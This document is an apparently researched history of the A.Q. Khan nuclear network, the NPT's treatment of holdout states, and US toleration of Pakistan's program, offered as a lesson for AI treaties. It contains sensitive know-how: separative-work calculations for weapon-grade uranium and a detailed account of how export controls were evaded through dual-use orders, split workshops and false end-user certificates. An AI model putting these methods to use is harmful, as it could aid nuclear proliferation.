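# The A.Q. Khan Network and the Cost of Tolerating a Nuclear Holdout

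## The treaty, the states outside it, and how uranium is enriched

The A.Q. Khan network was a group of engineers, traders and workshop owners in several countries who sold nuclear enrichment technology from the 1980s until 2003. Its head was Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built up Pakistan's own enrichment program with parts bought abroad. Khan and his associates provided Iran and Libya with centrifuge designs, components and some complete machines, and Libya with nuclear weapon designs as well, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), an announcement of sanctions. The department was more guarded about North Korea, writing only that the United States "believes" the network supplied centrifuge technology there. Pakistan had never joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT),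 and American governments that wanted its help in Afghanistan tolerated its weapons program for long stretches. The sales therefore bear on whether members of any agreement to restrict a dangerous technology, including the agreements now under discussion for artificial intelligence, can tolerate capable states that refuse to join.

A holdout is a state that could build the restricted technology but stays outside the agreement. Toleration is other states' decision to let a holdout's program continue, with or without conditions. Onward diffusion is the spread of the technology from the holdout to other states or groups by sale, barter, gift, theft or release.

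### The bargain and its inspectors

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and has two classes of member. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

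Non-nuclear members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept inspection of their nuclear activities (Article III). In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology and to take part in its exchange (Article IV), and every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI). The five nuclear-weapon states also promise not to transfer their weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make its own (Article I).

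Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless inspections will cover the material. But the rule binds only members. Pakistan had made no NPT promises, so it broke none when a centrifuge was sold from Pakistan to Libya, though Libya broke its own by buying in secret. Miller and Scheinman, in *Israel, India, and Pakistan*, written during George W. Bush's first term when reports of Pakistani transfers were already circulating, called the problem "arguably intrinsic to Pakistan's non-NPT status". Still, a state can refuse to give up its own weapons and accept rules about what it sells. As Miller and Scheinman pointed out, France stayed out of the treaty until 1992 but belonged from the start to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on common limits to their nuclear trade.

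The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the system of accounts and inspections, which is called safeguards. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, and the agency checks that the declaration is correct and complete. Checking that it is complete is much harder. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, explains in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that finding a clandestine plant usually takes intelligence capabilities the agency does not have, so it relies on tips from governments and on open sources such as satellite images. An Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement the agency introduced in 1997, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. None of the eight states whose safeguards breaches had reached the agency's board by 2020 had such a protocol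 in force at the time. The agency cannot physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material, and its main recourse is to report the state to the UN Security Council.

### Holdouts, cheats and a leaver

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined the treaty, and South Sudan has no known interest in nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists France, China, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa among the states that declined to join at first, some of which had active weapons programs. All five are now members.

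The 1967 cut-off makes it hard for the remaining three states to join the treaty. India first tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, and Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* notes that they can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. According to NTI's *NPT Tutorial*, this would require them to eliminate their weapons and open all their nuclear material to inspection. South Africa did give up its bombs, but it had no nuclear-armed rival next door, as Pakistan has in India.

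Each of the three holdouts has an item-specific agreement, a type older than the NPT, under which the IAEA inspects only the material and facilities named in it (Liou, *Legally bound*, IAEA). The agency concluded that the listed items in all three countries stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That finding does not rule out weapons work, on any scale, at unlisted sites.

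A cheat, unlike a holdout, has joined the treaty and accepted full inspection but secretly breaks its word, as Iran and Libya did. After more than two years of investigation, the IAEA board found in September 2005 that Iran's failures amounted to non-compliance, and it reported Iran to the Security Council the following February. UNIDIR's account records that Libya, by contrast, had taken corrective measures, and the board passed its case to the Council "for information purposes only". The board has no such procedure against a holdout, because a holdout has broken no safeguards promise on the sites it never listed.

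North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea joined in 1985, took seven years to conclude a safeguards agreement, and gave notice in March 1993 after inspectors found that its declaration did not match their measurements. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In October 2002 the United States confronted it with evidence of secret enrichment, and on 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The IAEA held that the safeguards agreement remained in force, but this made no practical difference. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Some governments do not accept the withdrawal, so counts of the treaty's parties vary between 190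 and 191.

A state can move from one of these positions towards the treaty to another. North Korea cheated before it left, and Iran may be close to leaving too. Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025) reported that the board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites the same month, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman promised in November to honor the treaty for as long as Iran remained a party.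 Eight days later the head of a parliamentary committee said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law by emergency procedure, according to the Russian-language NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

Iran, Libya and North Korea all belonged to the NPT when they dealt with the Khan network. Technology from Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, thus reached members that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and one of them, North Korea, later withdrew. Anyone who judges holdouts only by what they do with their own weapons will miss this spread of technology to treaty members.

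### What a centrifuge does, and how much work a bomb takes

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

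The two isotopes are hard to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. But their masses differ by a little over 1%, and a gas centrifuge uses that difference. It is a tall cylinder that spins at very high speed with a gaseous uranium compound inside. The heavier molecules concentrate slightly more towards the wall, so the gas nearer the axis holds a slightly larger share of uranium-235, and the machine releases an enriched stream and a depleted one. A single pass enriches the gas only slightly, so operators join many machines into a cascade, a series of stages that each send enriched gas forward to the next stage and depleted gas back to the one before.

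Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The definition starts from a value function, which assigns a number to uranium according to its share x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either direction. Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of feed with share f, and turns out a mass P of product with share p and a mass W of waste, or tails, with share w. Nothing disappears, so F = P + W and fF = pP + wW. The separative work is the value of what comes out less the value of what went in:

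SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

When masses are in kilograms, separative work is in SWU. Suppose the product is 25 kg of 90% HEU, the feed is natural uranium at 0.711%, and the tails are at 0.3%. The two balance equations give about 5,456 kg of feed and 5,431 kg of tails. With V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, the separative work is about 4,820 SWU. An operator short of uranium can lower the tails assay to 0.25%, which cuts the feed to about 4,870 kg but raises the work to about 5,200 SWU. The usual round figure is therefore 5,000 SWU, which would take a year at a plant with 2,500 centrifuges that each delivered 2 SWU a year.

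The 25 kg figure resembles the IAEA's "significant quantity", the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. Strictly, the threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU. At 90% enrichment, that means nearly 28 kg of uranium metal, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade is done at low enrichment levels. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant must remove about 825 of the others. Going on to 20% means removing another 140, and going from there to 90% means removing fewer than 30. Measured in separative work, reactor fuel at 4% has already received about three quarters of the effort needed for weapon-grade material, and uranium at 20% more than nine tenths. A civilian enrichment plant, which Article IV permits under safeguards, therefore does most of the work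 needed to produce weapon-grade uranium. This is why the sale of centrifuges matters much more than the sale of most other nuclear goods.

Enrichment is also the step at which a weapons program is most likely to stall. The United States was confident enough in its first uranium bomb to use it in war without testing the design, but getting the uranium had taken several years of industrial effort. Centrifuges later made enrichment easier to hide, since a centrifuge plant is compact and draws modest power. But thousands of fast-spinning machines have to run together for months with few breakdowns, and much of the skill of keeping them running is tacit knowledge, learned by practice and not recorded in any drawing. Khan's customers could, in the U.S. State Department's phrase, "leapfrog the slow, incremental stages" of a weapons program, but how far each got depended a good deal on whether it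 had, or could train, people to use what it had bought.

### Two forms of the claim

A reassuring view of the holdouts is that tolerating them did no harm or, in a weaker form, that the treaty survived them and the harm was acceptable.

No published defense of the strong form has turned up in writing about nuclear weapons or AI, though one may exist. The closest is a view that Miller and Scheinman attribute to Bush administration officials, who thought the real danger was the bomb in the hands of hostile regimes or terrorists and saw little connection between that danger and the arsenals of the existing nuclear powers, including the three holdouts. Miller and Scheinman thought the officials were wrong to separate the two. They write that American officials had long judged each new nuclear state by whether it might conceivably attack the United States, a test that Israel, India and Pakistan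 passed. That test did not cover whether a friendly holdout might equip an unfriendly third state.

Some respected sources come close to the weaker form, although they are usually praising the treaty, not defending toleration as a policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American research institute, judged that the NPT had "lived up to its promise". It counted more states that had abandoned weapons programs since 1970 than had begun them, and only three that had refused to join. It published this a year after Khan's public admission, when the network was already publicly known. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, still calls the treaty "remarkably successful" overall, with four nuclear-armed states outside it by her count, including North Korea. Survival is a fairly low standard, however. The treaty's legal obligations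 stand, but the review conference Hanson was writing about became the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

In debates about AI, people cite the nuclear holdouts mostly as a precedent for restraint. They argue that if nobody bombed Israel, India or Pakistan for building nuclear weapons, a treaty on AI should not threaten its non-signatories with force. This argument describes how other states behaved but leaves out the harm that resulted from their restraint. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says that states outside an AI agreement would have to be sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred or otherwise blocked from harmful development. Someone who held the strong form of the argument would not need that condition. Baker's condition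 concerns what a non-party develops, and Pakistan's case adds the problem of what a non-party passes on to others.

The strong form is false if even one buyer got materially closer to a bomb through technology from a tolerated program. The weaker form depends on how tolerance compares with whatever else governments could have done about Pakistan, including sanctions, sabotage and war, and on whether the sales would have happened anyway. It also depends on who judges whether the harm is acceptable, since the US government and one within range of a new arsenal may well disagree.

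## How a network for buying centrifuge parts became one for selling them

### The theft at Urenco

Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, and within months its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. He first tried to buy a French reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. After India's first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, Pakistan put far more resources into the effort and also began work on enriched uranium. That September Khan, then working in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto offering to help. According to Breivik and Toft's *The A. Q. Khan network* (2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, he was told that Pakistan would need him, but that he should stay where he was for a while and learn more.

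Since May 1972 Khan had worked for FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory that served Urenco, the consortium in which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany jointly developed centrifuges. His job was to strengthen the metal parts so the centrifuges could spin faster. The Dutch authorities gave him a limited security clearance, partly because they thought his wife was Dutch, though she was a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport. The clearance did not cover Urenco's plant at Almelo, but he visited it within a week of starting work and went back repeatedly with his employers' consent. In late 1974 his job was to translate documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the more advanced G-2, and he had 16 days of unsupervised access to them.

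Khan had permission to take some classified manufacturing reports home. According to the secret report of a 1979 Dutch inquiry, excerpted on the website Kernenergie in Nederland (2004), FDO needed the reports in English, and Khan volunteered his wife as translator.

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO and a colleague of Khan's, raised the alarm. He telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously twice in 1975 to report his suspicions of a foreign co-worker. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an official re-examination of the case for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior, accepts the calls as established. In September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, Veerman gave the parent company's directors the details in front of an officer of the Dutch security service. In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph state secrets, so Khan was still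 trying to collect information from the firm a year and a half after leaving it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, saying it had too little work for him.

FDO moved Khan off enrichment work in October 1975, after he asked suspicious questions at a trade show in Switzerland. He left for Pakistan on 15 December with copied centrifuge blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). The list was perhaps as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan had hardly any industry that could make centrifuge parts and the list named firms that already did.

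### Kahuta and its suppliers

Pakistan's effort to buy centrifuge parts began before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975, S.A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors.

Khan first worked under the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and soon quarreled with it. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own organization, later renamed Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), and put him in charge of building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. The commission remained responsible for designing the bomb. KRL enriched its first uranium on 4 April 1978 with a centrifuge now known as the P-1. The plant was not fully operational until 1984 because centrifuges kept breaking down. Breivik and Toft blame the breakdowns on political pressure to work quickly, which led the engineers to take shortcuts on precision,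 and note that Pakistan could not buy a solution to these faults abroad.

Pakistan could buy nearly everything else. Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge. The tubes were made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that later centrifuges needed. The Dutch government asked the companies not to deliver them, but no export ban covered them, and the order was too large for the companies to refuse. German and Swiss firms also sold to Pakistan. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who first dealt with Khan in the 1970s, was still supplying him 25 years later.

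Most of these sales were legal, or close to it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had drawn up a "trigger list" of goods that its members would export only under IAEA safeguards. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*, the list covered specifically nuclear equipment but not dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Inverters were dual-use. A buyer could therefore avoid the controls on centrifuge plants by ordering a plant in small pieces from firms in different countries.

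### Why American analysts missed it until 1978

Orders for inverters exposed the program because the specifications suited only enrichment centrifuges. Pakistan bought a batch in 1977 from Emerson Electric, an American company with operations in Britain, and then tried to buy more, according to a 1979 British file summarized in NonPro Archive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023). British officials took months to act, and a shipment had already left by the time they banned such exports in November 1978. Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the devices.

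American intelligence analysts had been expecting Pakistan to build a plutonium bomb. Declassified estimates in the National Security Archive's *Nationalistic Pakistani Officials Insisted That Their Country had an "Unfettered Right ..."* (2010) deal almost exclusively with plutonium. One, from December 1975, concluded that Pakistan might have a device as early as 1978 if it had access to a reprocessing plant. A CIA study dated 26 April 1978 was still assessing the French reprocessing plant and the Karachi reactor that would feed it, three weeks after Kahuta had first enriched uranium.

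The assumption that Pakistan would pursue plutonium seemed reasonable, because plutonium had a central place in existing arsenals and Pakistan was openly negotiating for a plant to extract it. The United States had also worked since 1960 with the Dutch, British and West German governments to keep centrifuge technology secret (Burr 2019, *Maintain Impediments*), and the analysts may have trusted that secrecy too much. In a 1974 estimate, analysts mentioned a clandestine centrifuge program but thought one was "highly unlikely" to get under way without some sign. They did not consider that the sign might come too late. The 1975 update did not examine what a country would need to assemble a centrifuge plant from dual-use goods. By some accounts, analysts doubted that Pakistan was competent to build one. They might have taken warning from China's first test, in 1964, which they had expected to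 use plutonium but which used enriched uranium.

Even after the discovery, officials were slow to believe that Pakistan could build a working centrifuge plant. In September 1978 the State Department knew that Pakistan was "shopping around" for centrifuge technology, but it planned to stress to Congress the "enormous" difficulty of making it work. By January 1979 American intelligence judged that Pakistan might soon have all the essential components. The US arms control agency estimated that diplomatic pressure on suppliers then delayed the plant by about two years.

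Sources disagree about when American intelligence officials asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan. Breivik and Toft write that American officials persuaded the Dutch to leave him free while he was still at FDO, so that they could go on watching him. Laufer records two such requests but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. If Breivik and Toft are right, some American officials were following a centrifuge spy while others were writing estimates that ignored centrifuges. The surviving files may never be enough to settle the date. The newspaper Dawn reported that Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, said a 1978 American report that could help explain Khan's activities was missing, and that he feared someone had destroyed it.

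### What China gave Pakistan

The best-documented Chinese contribution is a bomb design. According to Laufer, Khan acquired blueprints in the early 1980s of the device China exploded in its fourth nuclear test, in 1966. The strongest evidence came from Libya, which handed over weapon documents at the end of 2003. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes dated, handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, and the notes name the experts. The note-takers also mocked the rival bomb program at Pakistan's atomic energy commission, which suggests that they worked for Khan. The warhead in the design weighed about 500 kilograms and was less than a meter across.

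The IAEA examined the same papers and wrote in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) that it had established the likely origin and route of most of the sensitive information, partly with Pakistan's help. It did not name the country of origin, so the attribution to China rests on what others have reported about the notes. The notes are unusually specific, and the attribution is probably right.

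Evidence of Chinese help with enrichment is thinner. Chinese technicians worked at Kahuta in the early 1980s, and a 1983 State Department report raised the possibility that China was helping Pakistan produce bomb material as well as design a bomb. Breivik and Toft consider the extent of official Chinese help unknown. China did not join the NPT until 1992, so neither country had accepted the treaty's ban on such transfers when China gave Pakistan the bomb design that Khan later sold to Libya.

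### From buying to selling

The usual explanation for the turn to selling begins with leftover stock. In the 1980s KRL began replacing the P-1, which has an aluminium rotor, with the P-2, a version of the German G-2 with a maraging steel rotor. The P-2 can spin about twice as fast, so each machine enriches more uranium. Pakistan no longer needed its P-1 parts, which left Khan with a stock he could sell. At about the same time, he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's own program required. Western intelligence services noticed the extra orders but did not understand them, because they believed he was working only for Pakistan. The P-1 machines shipped to Iran in the mid-1990s included 500 that had either been used in Pakistan's program or come from the network's contractors.

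Khan was looking for buyers before he had much surplus hardware to offer, so the surplus cannot have been his original reason for selling. In 2007 members of the network told the IAEA, and Libya then confirmed, that Khan had met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell him centrifuge technology. The official declined because Libya lacked the people and industry to use it. Kahuta was not yet fully operational then, and KRL seems to have mastered the more advanced machines only in the late 1980s. The surplus did make orders cheap and quick to fill once Khan found buyers.

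Albright and Hinderstein name money, pan-Islamism and resentment of Western nuclear controls as Khan's motives, and add that exports brought further business to his foreign partners. The partners' interest deserves more weight than it usually gets, because firms and middlemen who had spent a decade equipping Kahuta stood to lose their best customer once Pakistan could make its own parts. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that members of the network also supplied India's centrifuge program, so these suppliers seem to have had no particular loyalty to Pakistan.

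The arrangements Pakistan made to help Khan buy centrifuge parts also allowed him to sell them. He had what Breivik and Toft call a blank cheque at KRL, with practically unlimited funds to spend at his own discretion and access to cargo planes. Customs officers did not inspect his imports or exports. This exemption was meant to hide parts coming in from Europe, but it also hid the parts he sent out. How much his superiors knew is disputed, but the exemption meant that ordinary officials could not stop his shipments.

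The network traded from Dubai, where the free zone placed few meaningful controls on shipments. The family of Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, owned a company there. Tahir later told Royal Malaysia Police detectives that he took over the company in 1985, won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to KRL, and met Khan and his European suppliers through this work (*Press Release by Inspector General of Police*, 2004). He became the network's chief organizer and handled its money.

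The laboratory also advertised. From 1987 its scientists published papers on centrifuge construction, including details that Western governments would have kept classified. According to Breivik and Toft, KRL's stand at a 2000 arms exhibition in Karachi displayed conventional military equipment, but the defense publisher Jane's reported obtaining two catalogues there, one of dual-use goods and one headed "nuclear-related products".

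### How the mature business worked

By the late 1990s Khan was acting as a broker, and the goods he sold did not have to pass through Pakistan. The clearest example is Libya's order for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Each machine has about 100 different components, so the network had to find roughly a million parts.

An order began with the designs. Albright and Hinderstein call Khan's collection of centrifuge drawings and manufacturing manuals the key to his success, and the IAEA found that all the centrifuge know-how sold to Libya came from a single source. Intermediaries then divided the work among workshops, giving each only certain components that suited its machines and skills. Each workshop imported the metal or subassemblies it needed. Investigators identified at least half a dozen such workshops. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets. Tradefin, an engineering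 company in South Africa, built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it off. A plant in Malaysia made stationary aluminium parts.

The finished parts went to Dubai, usually with an end-user certificate that named a false final customer. There the network repackaged them and sent them on, which hid the destination from the workshop and the origin from anyone who later inspected the cargo. The network also stored equipment in Dubai, including much of an earlier Libyan order that a UN embargo in 1992 had kept from being delivered. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen some of this equipment and received part of it.

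The customer was supposed to assemble the machines, so the network sold training and advice. Tahir told the Malaysian police that a middleman had twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to operate a lathe. The network also offered continuing help with faults in assembly and operation; similar faults had delayed Kahuta for years. Tacit knowledge was the hardest thing to deliver through a chain of contractors, but the network also had trouble making some parts. Tradefin tried and failed to make P-2 rotors from maraging steel, and Libya never received the rotating parts for its P-2 machines.

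The network was fairly loosely organized. Tahir denied that it had a rigid hierarchy. Albright and Rietz estimate that it had upwards of 50 key people, and many of them were relatives, old colleagues or friends of friends. Its reach was still wide. The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland asked 18 states for legal assistance in investigating a single family, according to its *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011).

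### Who knew what they were making

The Malaysian plant belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a subsidiary of an oil services group. In 2001 Tahir offered it an order for aluminium parts, supposedly for the oil and gas business in Dubai. SCOPE set up a factory with about 30 permanent staff, and between December 2002 and August 2003 it sent four shipments to Dubai. The police valued the order at 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million. Laufer gives $13 million, which appears to be the ringgit figure mislabelled as dollars.

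The size of SCOPE's contribution is uncertain too. Albright and Hinderstein put it at 15% of the components destined for Libya, which would be about 150,000 parts. Laufer gives 25,000 for the whole contract. The police list of SCOPE parts seized on a ship bound for Libya in October 2003 already totals about 25,400 pieces, including 2,208 casings, and the police said that cargo was only part of what SCOPE had delivered.

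The police concluded that the firm's managers and staff did not know what the parts were for. Tahir had sent them a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, one of Friedrich's sons. Tinner took back each drawing when a component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his own personnel file. The police also showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not say with confidence that the parts came from a centrifuge.

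This verdict calls for caution. The police relied heavily on Tahir's statements, and the prime minister's son held a stake in SCOPE's parent group, as the Taipei Times (2008) reported. American officials reportedly doubted the account. The police also said that SCOPE had bought only uncontrolled grades of aluminium. But a June 2002 invoice, published by the Institute for Science and International Security in *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, lists tubes of a stronger grade that is on export control lists. The tubes were blanks for P-1 rotors, which another Malaysian company near SCOPE then made. The invoice was addressed to Urs Tinner, so it does not prove that anyone else at SCOPE understood the order. Machinists who made flanges and casings may well have believed they were making pump parts. However, the police were wrong to suggest that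 nothing sensitive had entered Malaysia.

The Tinners did know what their work was for. Friedrich obtained valves and other components through companies in Europe, his son Marco supplied machine tools through a Swiss firm, and Urs ran production at SCOPE. In 2012 all three pleaded guilty in a Swiss court and admitted that they had knowingly aided Libya's nuclear weapons effort and had understood its purpose by 1998 or 1999. The judges cited evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir. Urs has claimed that he falsified some centrifuge components, but the institute that published the invoices points out that he was pressing for quality control in March 2002.

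Johan Meyer, who ran Tradefin, admitted to prosecutors that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant. The Malaysian police believed that some European suppliers who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s were aware of the likely use, while others sold parts that resembled equipment for oil drilling or water treatment. The supply chain needed only a few people in key positions who knew what the parts were for, and the rest could be honest suppliers who didn't ask.

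### What was for sale, and what only Pakistan could provide

A customer could buy a single drawing or an entire plant. Libya ordered an entire plant, to be delivered ready to run, that could produce material for about ten bombs a year. The table lists the main goods and services and where each came from.

| On offer | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge drawings, manufacturing manuals and lists of suppliers | Urenco designs, as reworked and tested at KRL |
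| Complete P-1 machines and spare parts | Pakistan's surplus, later also contractors |
| New P-2 components | Workshops in several countries |
| Feed and withdrawal equipment, vacuum systems, piping and power supplies | South Africa, Turkey, Switzerland and others |
| Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | Disputed: Pakistan or North Korea |
| A machine shop for making centrifuge parts, with training | Mostly equipment from or through Spain and Italy |
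| A nuclear weapon design with assembly instructions | China, through Pakistan |
| Help with assembly and operation | Khan's specialists and the middlemen |

Most of the manufacturing took place in countries that had joined the NPT. The IAEA lists 13 countries where companies or individuals made or shipped equipment for the P-2 order: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, only Pakistan had not joined the treaty. Safeguards did not catch the trade because inspectors account for nuclear material, and centrifuge parts such as aluminium casings contain none. Control of such parts depended on each country's export laws.

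Those laws were often weak or unenforced. The Malaysian police argued that SCOPE had broken no rule, since the NPT had "no control over nuclear equipments such as centrifuge components". That misreads the treaty, because Article III covers specially designed enrichment equipment. But the article works only if a government turns it into domestic law, and Malaysian law had no provision for such parts. Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not solve the problem either. South Africa and Turkey were members, and Albright and Hinderstein point out that companies there could import sensitive goods from other members with almost no checks because their governments had promised to control those goods.

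Fewer links depended on Pakistan, but the rest of the chain could not have started without them. Urenco's secrets came from a plant in an NPT state under inspection, so inspection does not prevent theft. But Khan's customers wanted machines that Pakistan had built in quantity, run with uranium and corrected over years of breakdowns, rather than just Urenco's paper designs. In a non-nuclear-weapon state that had joined the treaty, inspectors would have had access to a plant running such machines. Pakistan let no inspectors into its centrifuge plants, and it could retire hundreds of machines without having to tell any foreign body where they went.

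By the end, even this dependence on Pakistan was weakening. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easy to copy, and that members held documents on making and testing bomb components. The Swiss parliamentary oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte, reported in *Fall Tinner* (2009) that investigators in Switzerland had found construction plans for nuclear weapons in material seized from the Tinners, who had received the plans through Khan's network. Anyone who copied the files would no longer have needed Pakistan to supply them.

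## What the United States tolerated, and on what terms

American officials learned in 1978 that Pakistan was secretly building a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium. Over the next twelve years they cut off aid to Pakistan, restored it, set limits on the nuclear program, and cut off aid again. Declassified US cables and memoranda show that officials usually knew when Pakistan broke a promise about enrichment or purchasing, and that for most of the 1980s they decided to do little about it.

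### The cut-off of April 1979

President Jimmy Carter's administration first used aid to press Pakistan over the reprocessing plant it was buying from France. It quietly stopped development aid in September 1977 and offered to resume it in October 1978, after France had canceled the sale. By then evidence of the centrifuge program was coming in. In January 1979 Ambassador Arthur Hummel showed satellite photographs of Kahuta to General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977. Zia called the charge ridiculous and offered to let American experts visit any place in Pakistan. When Hummel tried to accept, the foreign ministry refused, saying that India did not allow such inspections either.

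The Symington amendment of 1976 barred economic and military aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without full international safeguards. On 17 March 1979 the State Department's legal adviser found "convincing evidence" that it applied to Pakistan, and on 6 April the United States announced that it had suspended aid. Officials did no more than the law required. According to papers in the National Security Archive's 2010 collection, the suspension stopped new commitments but not payments already committed. Officials thought a nuclear Pakistan would be dangerous but also regarded the country as a "moderate state" in a region where Iran had just had a revolution.

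Two weeks later Hummel proposed a compromise in which Pakistan would keep enrichment to a research scale and accept safeguards on reprocessing, and American aid would resume. Two assistant secretaries of state had earlier suggested a larger package of $290 million in military and economic aid. Their colleagues rejected it, partly because Congress would not pay a country that was evidently trying to build a bomb.

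By June the State Department had concluded that its efforts had "reached a dead end" and that it could no longer reverse the enrichment program, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. It therefore settled for what a September memorandum to the secretary of state described as a "no-test/no-transfer" approach, under which Pakistan would neither explode a device nor pass sensitive technology to other states. American officials had thus identified transfers to other states as a separate danger more than four years before Khan made his offer to Libya.

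One source of this worry was a CIA warning report of 24 July 1979. John Despres, the national intelligence officer for nuclear proliferation, speculated that Pakistan might cooperate with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq and might even share "sensitive nuclear equipment". He reasoned that money and political support could still tempt Pakistani leaders who were unwilling to hand over a bomb. He had no evidence of a deal. Despres was right about Libya, and right that Pakistanis would be more willing to share equipment than weapons, but he did not name Iran or North Korea.

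Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nonproliferation, argued against making an exception for Pakistan. In a June memorandum, he told Carter that the United States had already made one for Israel and that a second would leave the policy with little consistency. Carter wrote on the memorandum that he agreed. But when Smith toured Western Europe in November to ask allies to take a harder line with Pakistan, he found "little enthusiasm".

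### The reversal after Afghanistan

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as the route for aid to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being". The administration asked Congress to waive the aid bans for as long as Pakistan did not test a weapon. The CIA reported that by April officials in Islamabad believed the United States had become "reconciled" to a Pakistani nuclear capability.

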